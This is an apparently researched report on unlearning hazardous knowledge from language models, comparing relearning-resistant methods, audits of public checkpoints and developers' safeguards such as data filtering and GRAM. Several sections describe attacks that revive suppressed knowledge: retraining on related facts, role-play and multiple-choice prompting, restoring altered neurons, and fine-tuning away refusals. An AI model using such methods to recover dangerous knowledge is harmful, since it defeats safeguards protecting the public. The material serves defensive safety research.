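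A short bout of retraining moves the weights only a small distance. If that is enough to bring the answers back, the unlearned model must be in a spot where the forget loss changes steeply. Sharpness-aware training looks for a flatter spot by minimising the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ), plus λ × L_retain(θ).

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest change the developer guards against. The software uses one gradient to estimate the worst small change, computes the update at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original ones. This takes about two gradient calculations per update, far fewer than TAR's simulated training run needs.

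Near a minimum, the loss rises by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance. With a curvature of 200, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 1. With a curvature of 2, the same move raises it by 0.01, and an attacker has to move the weights ten times as far to raise it by 1. But an attacker can still train for longer, and a model at a flat minimum may still contain the knowledge.

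Xiao and colleagues used sharpness-aware training as a baseline and report that their own method resisted relearning better than existing methods did. In their analysis, sharpness-aware training still changes the model mainly in directions that relearning easily reverses.

### Sparing what harmful and harmless knowledge share

Sondej and Yang studied what retraining repairs in an unlearned model. To make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", training can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also damage the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to give an answer after "is". In their measurements, the update that unlearned Paris also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. An attacker's harmless text relies on many of the same general abilities, so training on it repairs them and brings back the facts that depended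 on them.

This would explain why Deeb and Roger could revive some facts by training on others. Sondej and Yang support this explanation by splitting each unlearning run into two phases. As long as the error on retained text stayed within 0.1% of its starting value, the forgetting survived later retraining. Forgetting after the error passed that limit was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had tolerated a loss of up to 5%, well into the second phase.

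Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to keep training in the first phase by filtering each weight update. An update to a layer is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer, and the gradients that indicate how its output should change. CIR removes the common part of both lists before multiplying them. To find that part, it uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. If v is such a direction, with length 1, CIR replaces an activation a with

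a − (a · v)v,

and repeats this for each direction. Sondej and Yang removed the average plus 24 directions from the activations, and the average plus 36 from the gradients. They assume that whatever many hazardous passages have in common is probably general language or general science.

Suppose, for example, that the target fact to forget has activation (5, 2), a harmless fact has (5, 0.2), and the common direction is (1, 0). An unlearning update affects each fact in proportion to the dot product of its activation with the target's. Without CIR, the dot products are 29 for the target and 25.4 for the harmless fact, so the update affects the harmless fact 88% as much as the target. CIR removes the common direction from the target's activation in the update, leaving (0, 2). The dot products fall to 4 and 0.4, so the update affects the harmless fact 10% as much as the target.

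Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a new loss called MLP breaking, which changes the output of the model's MLP blocks on hazardous text until it no longer points in its original direction. They tested the combination on Llama 3.1 8B, using Deeb and Roger's approach of retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. The combination lowered accuracy after retraining 80 times as much on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity as the best other method, Circuit Breakers (called representation rerouting in the comparison by Che, Casper and colleagues). They stopped CIR once the error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a rise of up to 3% for the other methods.

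These multiples overstate the improvement because the rival methods achieved almost nothing. If a rival ends up 0.3 points below the original model, a method that ends up 24 points below it counts as 80 times as good. The test sets were also small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and the attack uses only a fifth of the facts for scoring. If that fifth comes out of those totals, the scores are based on about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions, so a single answer changes a score by three to five points.

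A bigger limitation is that CIR succeeded on known, listed facts. For each WMDP question, Sondej and Yang generated three simple sentences stating the fact and trained on those, whereas RMU's inventors had trained on research papers and code in the hope that the effect would spread to a whole field. Sondej and Yang accept that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Computing power might not prevent this, since CIR took less than 3 GPU-seconds per fact, and a million facts at that rate would take about 830 GPU-hours. But someone would first have to write them all down, and any fact missing from the list would stay in the model.

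### The minor components of representations

Xiao and colleagues studied the same problem by examining the directions, or components, along which a model's activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B, it mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed often more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

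Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c × T is 3, a component with a variance of 1 recovers by 95% and one with a variance of 0.01 by only 3%. By this formula alone, an attacker who trained a hundred times as long would also recover the minor component by 95%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen, because the updates along minor components largely cancel out across the training examples.

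Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components before it calculates the unlearning loss, which steers training towards the minor ones. A developer can use both methods together, because CIR removes components from the update while MCU removes them from what the loss measures. The table gives both methods' WMDP cybersecurity results, in percent, with Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

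| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

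By itself, MCU lowered the score after retraining by only 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP breaking, and it reduced general ability somewhat in both cases. CIR had a much larger effect, lowering the retrained score of MLP breaking by 18.6 points while leaving MMLU almost unchanged. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the retrained score by another 5.6 points. Minor components seem to matter mainly once CIR is already protecting the shared ones.

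If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the original score of 57.6% means it knows about 43% of the answers. After retraining, that estimate is back up to 39% with plain RMU, but is 9% with the full combination. Even the 9% may partly reflect better guessing learned in retraining. Sondej and Yang noticed that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which their attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Retraining a model that had never learned the facts would show how large this effect is, but nobody has such a model.

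The results also depend on the loss. RMU lowered the biology score from 64.0% to 26.7%, but retraining brought it back up to 49.8%. Adding CIR lowered the score after retraining only to 47.6%, although it raised MMLU from 45.5% to 63.7%. When used with RMU, CIR mostly prevented damage to general knowledge and did little to stop the hazardous knowledge from coming back.

### Another diagnosis, and a retest of CIR

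Li, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation in their 2026 paper on faithful erasure. In their account, training lowers the score in the easiest way, by using weights that previously had no part in the harmful answer to cancel it out. The original knowledge stays intact, and further training easily disrupts the cancellation.

Their method, FDCU, estimates whether each weight supports the harmful answer by multiplying the weight by its gradient. A positive product means the weight supports it. FDCU then slows or blocks changes to all the weights that don't support the answer and to those that matter for ordinary text, so unlearning has to work mainly on the weights that produced the answer.

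FDCU lowered the cybersecurity score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 29.8%, and retraining raised it to only 31.0%. With gradient ascent, retraining raised the score from 37.4% to 45.1%. But CIR did nearly as well as FDCU, with the score rising from 31.3% to 31.5%, and general accuracy was almost the same, at 58.7% for FDCU and 58.5% for CIR. The similarity is unsurprising because FDCU uses CIR's unlearning loss in these experiments.

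In this test CIR's cybersecurity score rose by 0.2 points, whereas Xiao and colleagues saw it rise by 17. The two teams used different models and attacks. Xiao and colleagues retrained on 80% of the facts, and Li, Li and colleagues on a random 20% of the forget set. The second attack may have been too mild to recover the knowledge that remained. Recovery figures depend on the method, the model and the attack, so figures from different papers are not a sound basis for ranking the repairs.

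Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise two more general objections. Some tests introduce so much new information that they re-teach the model, and outcomes vary considerably from task to task. Deeb and Roger's use of separate facts largely answers the first objection, but CIR's contrasting results illustrate the second.

Like other work on unlearning hazardous knowledge, methods built to resist retraining seem to spread directly from one paper to the next. Xiao and colleagues modelled their filtering of WMDP questions on Sondej and Yang's, and Li, Li and colleagues reused CIR's loss. CIR's inventors released it in their own repository. None of the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues ranked in OpenUnlearning was designed to resist retraining, so the framework has mainly made it easier to run methods that retraining can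 undo.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

All of these repairs alter weights that once contained the hazardous knowledge. Distillation leaves those weights behind. The developer first unlearns the knowledge in the ordinary way, even if that only suppresses it, and then trains a second network, the student, to imitate the first model's outputs. For each token in a body of text, the student's loss is

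−Σ p_teacher(x) × log p_student(x),

summed over every possible next token x. The student starts with random weights and sees only what the teacher puts out. Knowledge that the teacher holds but never shows has no route into the student, so retraining has nothing to revive. Distillation can in principle turn suppression into removal.

Distillation requires another training run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. A student trained for less time will probably know less than its teacher about everything, including the subjects the developer wanted to keep. Starting the student from the unlearned weights with random noise added would save computing power, but more of the old knowledge might survive.

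The method also requires the teacher's outputs to be free of the hazardous knowledge, which a low test score can't establish. A teacher may give the correct answer a probability of 2% and each wrong one 0.1%. It will almost never output the correct answer, but a student trained on those probabilities can learn which one is right. An audit of public checkpoints in November 2026 suggests that many unlearned models would pass on hazardous knowledge in this way if used as teachers.

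### The audit of 23 public checkpoints

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public checkpoints that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity text. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic published it on its alignment research blog on 23 November. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

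According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, the audit covered 23 model versions and the 1,987 questions in WMDP's cybersecurity set. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then scored the same questions by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

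In a made-up example, the two scores disagree on a question about the capital of Australia, where Canberra is option C. The standard test compares the probabilities of the letters. An unlearned model might give 26% to A, 25% to B, 24% to C and 25% to D, so it would choose A and fail. The same model would pass the second test if it gave the word "Canberra" a probability of 30% as the answer and "Sydney" 10%. Choosing a letter requires the model to match the answer to a label, and unlearning may have disrupted only that extra step.

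Sondej and Yang had found the opposite case. A loss that lowered the score of the harmful answer's words was very good at stopping the model from producing that answer, but the model could still pick it out of a list. Either test alone can miss knowledge that the other detects.

Some of the 14 models may have lost a good deal of the knowledge, since "most" could mean barely more than half. The other nine may still contain knowledge that neither scoring method reveals. Someone who had never learned the material might also pick some correct answers from their wording, though random choice among four options would succeed only 25% of the time. The 23 checkpoints are those that researchers happened to publish, so 14 out of 23 (61%) is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails in general.

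### Disruption and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap also examined how unlearning had lowered the scores by comparing individual neurons before and after it. A neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the model's running computation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so a change in its firing shows fairly directly what unlearning has altered.

They found two mechanisms. According to Infobae, the methods with the best results on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on text about cybersecurity but stay weak on other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. One would expect something like this from a loss such as RMU's, which rewards pushing activations on hazardous text far from their normal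 values and penalises any change on other text.

The second group includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. Models trained with these methods seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in the late layers, and the damage extends to ordinary text. TAR was designed to withstand retraining, but it may do so by making the suppression harder to undo, without removing the underlying knowledge.

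In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons and that the recovery was partial. The experiment used no new training text from which the models could have relearned the answers.

A simpler explanation for the low scores would be that the models had learned to refuse to answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, tested this on a few checkpoints unlearned on WMDP biology. Only one had a clearly identifiable refusal mechanism, and disabling it cut that model's refusal rate from 98% to 0% but did not restore its knowledge. The test was small, and several of the other checkpoints were too damaged to assess, but it suggests that suppression often involves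 more than learned refusal.

Shone and Dunlap conclude, according to Infobae, that a method that truly erased the dangerous information might not do well on current tests. *SHRED* had found that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the text supplied for unlearning, so a method that deleted only what the text teaches would get a mediocre result. A method that recognises the subject and scrambles everything about it can bring the whole score down to chance. Choosing an unlearning method by its WMDP score may therefore favour methods that disrupt knowledge over those that erase it.

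CIR avoids this by training on sentences derived from the questions, but it covers only what those sentences state. Shone and Dunlap doubt that unlearning can completely remove cybersecurity knowledge from a trained model if that knowledge was not on the list of things to remove. They suggest separating such knowledge during training. Anthropic has explored this approach with an experimental method called GRAM, though not in any Claude model.

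The audit did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It used other groups' research checkpoints, not Anthropic's commercial models, so it provides no evidence that Anthropic has applied unlearning to Claude. Inc. Russia also points out that the results concern particular models and methods and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Microsoft's test on invented authors

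A week later, on 30 November, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) publicised *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a paper released in August. Five of its eight authors are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and three are at Microsoft. The study used a Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and TOFU's invented authors, so it did not test unlearning on Microsoft's own models.

The attacks in this study used only prompts. The team unlearned two of the 200 authors with four methods and asked the 40 questions about them in eight styles, such as role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third gave each answer a leakage score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

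| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Recovery, average of eight styles | Recovery, multiple choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% | – |

The abstract reports forget quality above 0.91 and recovery of up to 84.3% in the same sentence, but the two figures come from different methods. RMU had the 84.3% recovery rate, but its forget quality was only 0.765. The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 had recovery rates of 72.8% to 75.3%, only 12 to 15 points below the model that had not unlearned anything. Forget quality is a lenient measure with only 40 questions, so a model can score 0.999 and still retain a fair amount of the knowledge.

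But the recovery rates may be too high. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name. The main results compare the unlearned models with the model before unlearning, but not with a retain model on the same prompts. A retain model would also guess some answers and get some of the wording right. If it scored above the 0.2 threshold on half the prompts, a rate of 73% would be much less alarming.

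The automatic scoring adds to this uncertainty. Its leakage scores correlated strongly (0.924) with how much a response's wording overlapped with the correct answer, and that overlap can be high even when the response is false. A person who checked ten of the responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In the other three, the software had counted two plausible but false answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery.

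The methods also differed in which answers they leaked. Across 320 combinations of question and prompt style, the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29. A team that found the prompts that broke one method would therefore learn little about where another was weak.

Translation into seven other languages recovered far less. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks, although an earlier experiment had recovered facts about Harry Potter by asking in Russian. The team may have missed some leaks because it measured them by overlap in wording. If a model replied in Arabic or Japanese and the reference answer was in English, a correct reply would have scored close to zero. The leak rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which is roughly what this flaw would produce.

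## What developers used to limit hazardous knowledge, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI say they limit misuse of their models' hazardous knowledge by filtering training data, training models to refuse, and screening the inputs and outputs of served models. In the accounts discussed here, none of them reports applying unlearning to a released model. The closest case is a set of open-weight research models from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, some of which combine data filtering with a method related to RMU. Anthropic has tested storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts of a model, but has not used this in Claude.

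### What the companies report

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. xAI gave Grok 4 safety training and put a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It also filters incoming requests, with separate filters for biological and chemical weapons. In its own tests, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, and about 1% at most when testers added a jailbreak. For a smaller model a month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed reminder of the safety policy and input filters. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds a new and more robust input filter.

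The word "unlearning" appears in the Grok 4 card only in the title of the WMDP paper, which xAI cites as the source of a test. xAI may still have tried unlearning, but the card covers measures as small as a system prompt warning about jailbreaks, so it would be odd to leave out a deliberate change to the weights.

OpenAI had fewer options with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI could not revoke access afterwards. OpenAI filtered the training data and trained the models to refuse, but anyone who wants filters like those around OpenAI's hosted models has to add their own.

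In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs for dangerous content. It notes that neither safeguard changes the knowledge in the model itself.

The table also draws on the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, and on *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which lists developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. A dash means that the table leaves the point open.

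| Developer and model | Unlearning | Filtering of training data | Refusals | Filters around the model | WMDP as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open-weight, August 2025) | Not mentioned in its account of training | Yes, especially for biosecurity | Trained to refuse | Left to whoever runs the model | Not among the tests listed |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Not mentioned as a safeguard | Yes, for quality and safety in general | Safety training and system prompt | Yes | Yes |
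| xAI, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | – | – | Trained to refuse | Yes | – |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Not mentioned in its account of training | – | Tested for weapons requests | – | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude | Not among the safeguards it lists | Mentioned without precise details | Trained to refuse | Yes | – |
| Meta | – | Mentioned without precise details | – | – | – |

The table does not cover Google or Mistral. The evidence on filtering is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they listed gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result.

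### WMDP as a test of what models know

xAI did adopt half of what Li and colleagues released in 2024. It uses the WMDP questions to measure its models' knowledge, but does not report using RMU to remove any of it. Through its programming interface, xAI reports that Grok 4 scored 87% on biology, 83% on chemistry and 79% on cybersecurity. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 83%, 77% and 72% of the answers.

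These scores are better evidence about unlearning than the lack of any mention of it in the card. They are hard to reconcile with effective unlearning of the same subjects, since RMU had left its inventors' models not far above chance on biology and cybersecurity. xAI reports the scores under the names of its deployed products, so the simpler reading is that it had not unlearned this knowledge from Grok 4, though it removed its safeguards before the tests and could in principle have tested a copy from before unlearning.

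The benchmark is less informative as scores approach the ceiling, and some of the biology questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. xAI also ran harder tests. Grok 4 correctly answered 60% of the text questions in a practical virology test on which human experts scored 22.1%. It scored 47% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts.

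xAI's response to these results was to add narrow filters against biological weapons to all its products, and others against chemical weapons. This resembles a use that Li and colleagues had suggested for WMDP without unlearning, in which a high score leads to closer scrutiny of the model. For cybersecurity, xAI considered its refusal policy sufficient because Grok 4 was still weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. It did not test radiological or nuclear knowledge, partly because governments restrict that information and models are therefore less likely to train on it.

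xAI kept using the WMDP benchmark. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names WMDP in describing how the company builds outside standards into its tests, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the one for Grok 4.6 list it among the biology and chemistry tests. One of WMDP's authors had listed an affiliation with xAI, which may have encouraged the company to use the benchmark. OpenAI's list of tests for gpt-oss includes several other kinds of biology questions but not WMDP, so xAI's practice doesn't show that the whole industry adopted it.

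### Unlearning in company research

IBM came closer to using unlearning itself. In June 2024, five researchers there proposed a way to make existing methods more effective. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, call it SPUNGE. It works in three steps:

1. Split the forget set by some attribute. For toxic text, they used the group that the text attacks, such as women or Muslims.
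2. Start from the original model each time and unlearn each subset separately, which produces several unlearned models.
3. Merge these models into one.

The merging step measures how much each weight in each copy has changed from its original value. It discards the smallest changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly increases or decreases, and averages only those in that direction. If a weight changed by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 in three copies, its change in the merged model would be +0.35.

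On Zephyr-7B, RMU alone lowered the share of toxic completions from 20.48% to 14.61%, and RMU with SPUNGE lowered it to 9.89%. Average accuracy on ten general benchmarks hardly changed. Kadhe and colleagues report that, on WMDP, SPUNGE improved the removal of biology knowledge by up to 11.8% and of cybersecurity knowledge by up to 4%. If these are relative reductions, like their toxicity figures, the biology result is a drop of only about 3.5 points for a model that already scored 30%.

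In a footnote on the toxicity experiments, the team reported that it could not get satisfactory results from RMU on Llama 2 7B, because the settings were hard to tune and Li and colleagues, who invented the method, had given no guidance for that model. RMU did work on Zephyr, for which they had published settings. If specialists had trouble moving the method from one 7-billion-parameter model to another, a company applying it to its own, much larger model could expect more.

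IBM staff ran these experiments on other companies' models, so this is not quite a case of a company trying unlearning on its own models. The same is true of *WAGLE*, which IBM Research also lists among its publications and which finds the weights that matter most for unlearning. Its experiments covered the TOFU and WMDP benchmarks and used models including Zephyr and Llama 2. Like Microsoft's Harry Potter model, these projects show that companies were interested in unlearning, but not that they put it into products.

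### Filtering the text before training

Filtering training data has an advantage over unlearning because a model cannot retain a document it was never trained on. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, focusing mainly on hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

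OpenAI then ran its own retraining attack, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach "High", the capability level at which its safety rules call for stronger protection. It also found that on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without such training. The second finding matters for the decision to release the model, but it is of little use for judging the filter. OpenAI reported no comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filtering contributed.

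O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared models trained on unfiltered text with models trained on text that had passed through a two-stage filter. They trained all the models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters and the same amount of training.

The developers first had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget text. They then searched every training document for these terms, using a simple text search that takes little computation. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. A small classifier checked the rest to identify those about dangerous biology. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

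The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes everything the word search catches, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version applies the classifier only in a short final phase, where it reduces the share of documents deleted from 9.4% to 5.0%. Both versions discard a lot of harmless text, which the team accepted to miss fewer dangerous documents.

Deep Ignorance, a 2025 paper on filtering pretraining data, dropped WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, to limit guessing from the form of the answers. It also used a version of the test that shows the model no options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple choice, where circuit breaking, the post-training method used for comparison, lowered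 scores slightly more than filtering did.

### How filtering compares under attack

Circuit breaking, or representation rerouting, belongs to the same family as RMU. It trains a small set of added weights so that the model's activations on harmful text become perpendicular to their original values, while those on harmless text stay the same. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) might become (−1, 3). A layer that responds to the old direction then receives no signal from the new activation.

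Filtering withstood retraining better than circuit breaking did. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of WMDP's biology text, whereas other safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

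But 10,000 steps took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text would be harder for attackers to get than computing power. They point out that even WMDP was expensive to make, and that text on real weapons would be even harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this text an attacker would need.

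Two features of the study favour the filter. The team took its search terms from documents that Li and colleagues had assembled around the WMDP questions, so the terms closely matched what the test would cover. RMU had the same advantage. The team also saw no loss of general ability, but its test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. Early unlearning methods did some of their worst damage in virology, so the results don't show whether filtering does better there.

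Filtering also can't stop a model from using text supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included an abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions well, but models with circuit breaking did not. The two defences therefore complement each other, and combining them also worked better than filtering alone when the prompt included example questions with answers. No defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

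EleutherAI released the models' weights, including those of versions with post-training safeguards. This is the closest case to developer adoption discussed here, because EleutherAI applied an unlearning-type method to models it had trained itself and then released them. But it made the models for research on safeguards. It stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology, never turned the models into chatbots, and says they can't compete with other open models of their size.

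O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Two other groups had filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that this sometimes made their models easier to attack. O'Brien's team also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching its models false biology, but this failed. Training on the false documents often raised scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because it made the models better at recognising the style of the right answers.

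### Knowledge in removable parts

A filtered model cannot provide hazardous knowledge to anyone, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to ask. A developer could train one model with the virology papers and another without them, but few could afford to do that for a large model. In July 2026, a team from the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

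GRAM has to be part of training from the beginning, so it is an alternative to unlearning.

1. The developer sorts the training text into general text and one group for each dual-use subject, meaning a subject with both helpful and harmful uses. The main experiment had four groups: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp is a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code.
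2. Each layer of the network gets some extra neurons for each subject, next to its ordinary MLP block. Each set of extra neurons, or module, was a tenth as wide as the main block.
3. When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The software then updates the virology module, while the general weights mostly stay frozen.
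4. When the model trains on general text, the software updates the general weights. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the general part learns to work with or without one.
5. After training, the developer leaves a module in place for approved users or switches it off. Before publishing the weights, it could delete the module altogether.

In symbols, a layer with input h produces

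output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where E₁ is the main block, the other E's are the four modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues updated the general weights, described as "mostly frozen" in step 3, on about half of the batches of dual-use text. Anthropic explains the method as freezing these weights whenever the model learns from such text. The setting is a compromise, because more updates make the model better at the subject when the module is on but let more of the subject leak into the general weights, which everyone gets.

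### How well the modules worked

The team measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text on a subject, and expressed the result as a share of training:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject this well) / (all the training the ordinary model received).

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and after 6,000 steps it predicts virology papers as well as a GRAM model does with its virology module off. The GRAM model's ratio is then 0.6. Even a model trained on no virology papers will have a ratio well above zero, because much of any paper is ordinary English.

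The first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own module. GRAM's ratio was 0.99 for stories about aliens when their module was on. It was 0.61 for stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any such stories. On the other 44 topics, the ratio was 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Only 1% of the tokens were on the four dual-use subjects. Roland and colleagues compared several ways to provide five versions of the model: one with only general knowledge, and four that also cover one subject each.

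| Method | Training for five versions | Parameters to keep | After brief retraining on a removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 5 times one model | 5 times one model | Most of the knowledge stays out |
| GRAM | Same as one model | Slightly more than one model | About the same as filtering |
| Add-on weights for a filtered model (LoRA) | Same as one model | Slightly more than one model | About the same as filtering |
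| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | Same as one model | 5 times one model | Retraining reversed most of the unlearning |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when given the forget text. The comparison does not include RMU or any method built to resist retraining, such as CIR. The result is consistent with the earlier relearning tests, but it does not show that GRAM beats the best unlearning available in 2026.

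Roland and colleagues also used a mild attack, retraining the models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger attack to bring back some of the knowledge, even in filtered models. The result is good evidence that GRAM can withstand a casual attempt to restore the knowledge, but only weak evidence that it can withstand a group with the whole virology literature.

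The LoRA method did about as well as GRAM in the table and is simpler. It first trains a model on general text, then freezes it and trains a small set of extra weights for each subject. But these sets of weights tended to interfere with one another, while GRAM's modules worked well together even though the model had never trained with all four on. GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels, a realistic problem because no developer can expect to find every dangerous document among trillions of tokens. When the team labelled only half of the training text, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, which treat unlabelled virology as general text. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it.

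The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between subjects the model had kept and lost widened as models grew. The team ran the two largest sizes only once each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the subject it kept departed from the trend, which they attribute to its settings. The largest commercial models are far bigger than 5 billion parameters. The team also measured only prediction, not whether a model can answer questions or help with a task, and did not study the effect of later training a model to follow instructions.

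Anthropic says GRAM has not been applied to any of its production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be". The company does not publish Claude's weights, but according to AE Studio (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work in July 2026 as one of several methods that might make open-weight models safer.

### Reasons that developers give

IBM offers the most direct explanation for why unlearning is not widely used. In an article on IBM's website, Nathalie Baracaldo, one of SPUNGE's inventors, said the methods were at an early stage and did not scale well enough. The article lists excessive forgetting as the biggest problem, followed by the lack of reliable tools to measure success. Newer methods such as CIR have made excessive forgetting less of a problem, but they have not done the same for scaling.

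Anthropic gives a reason not to rely on unlearning. In its experiment with GRAM, the unlearning technique only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it. The company presents this as a research finding and doesn't say that it considered and rejected unlearning for Claude.

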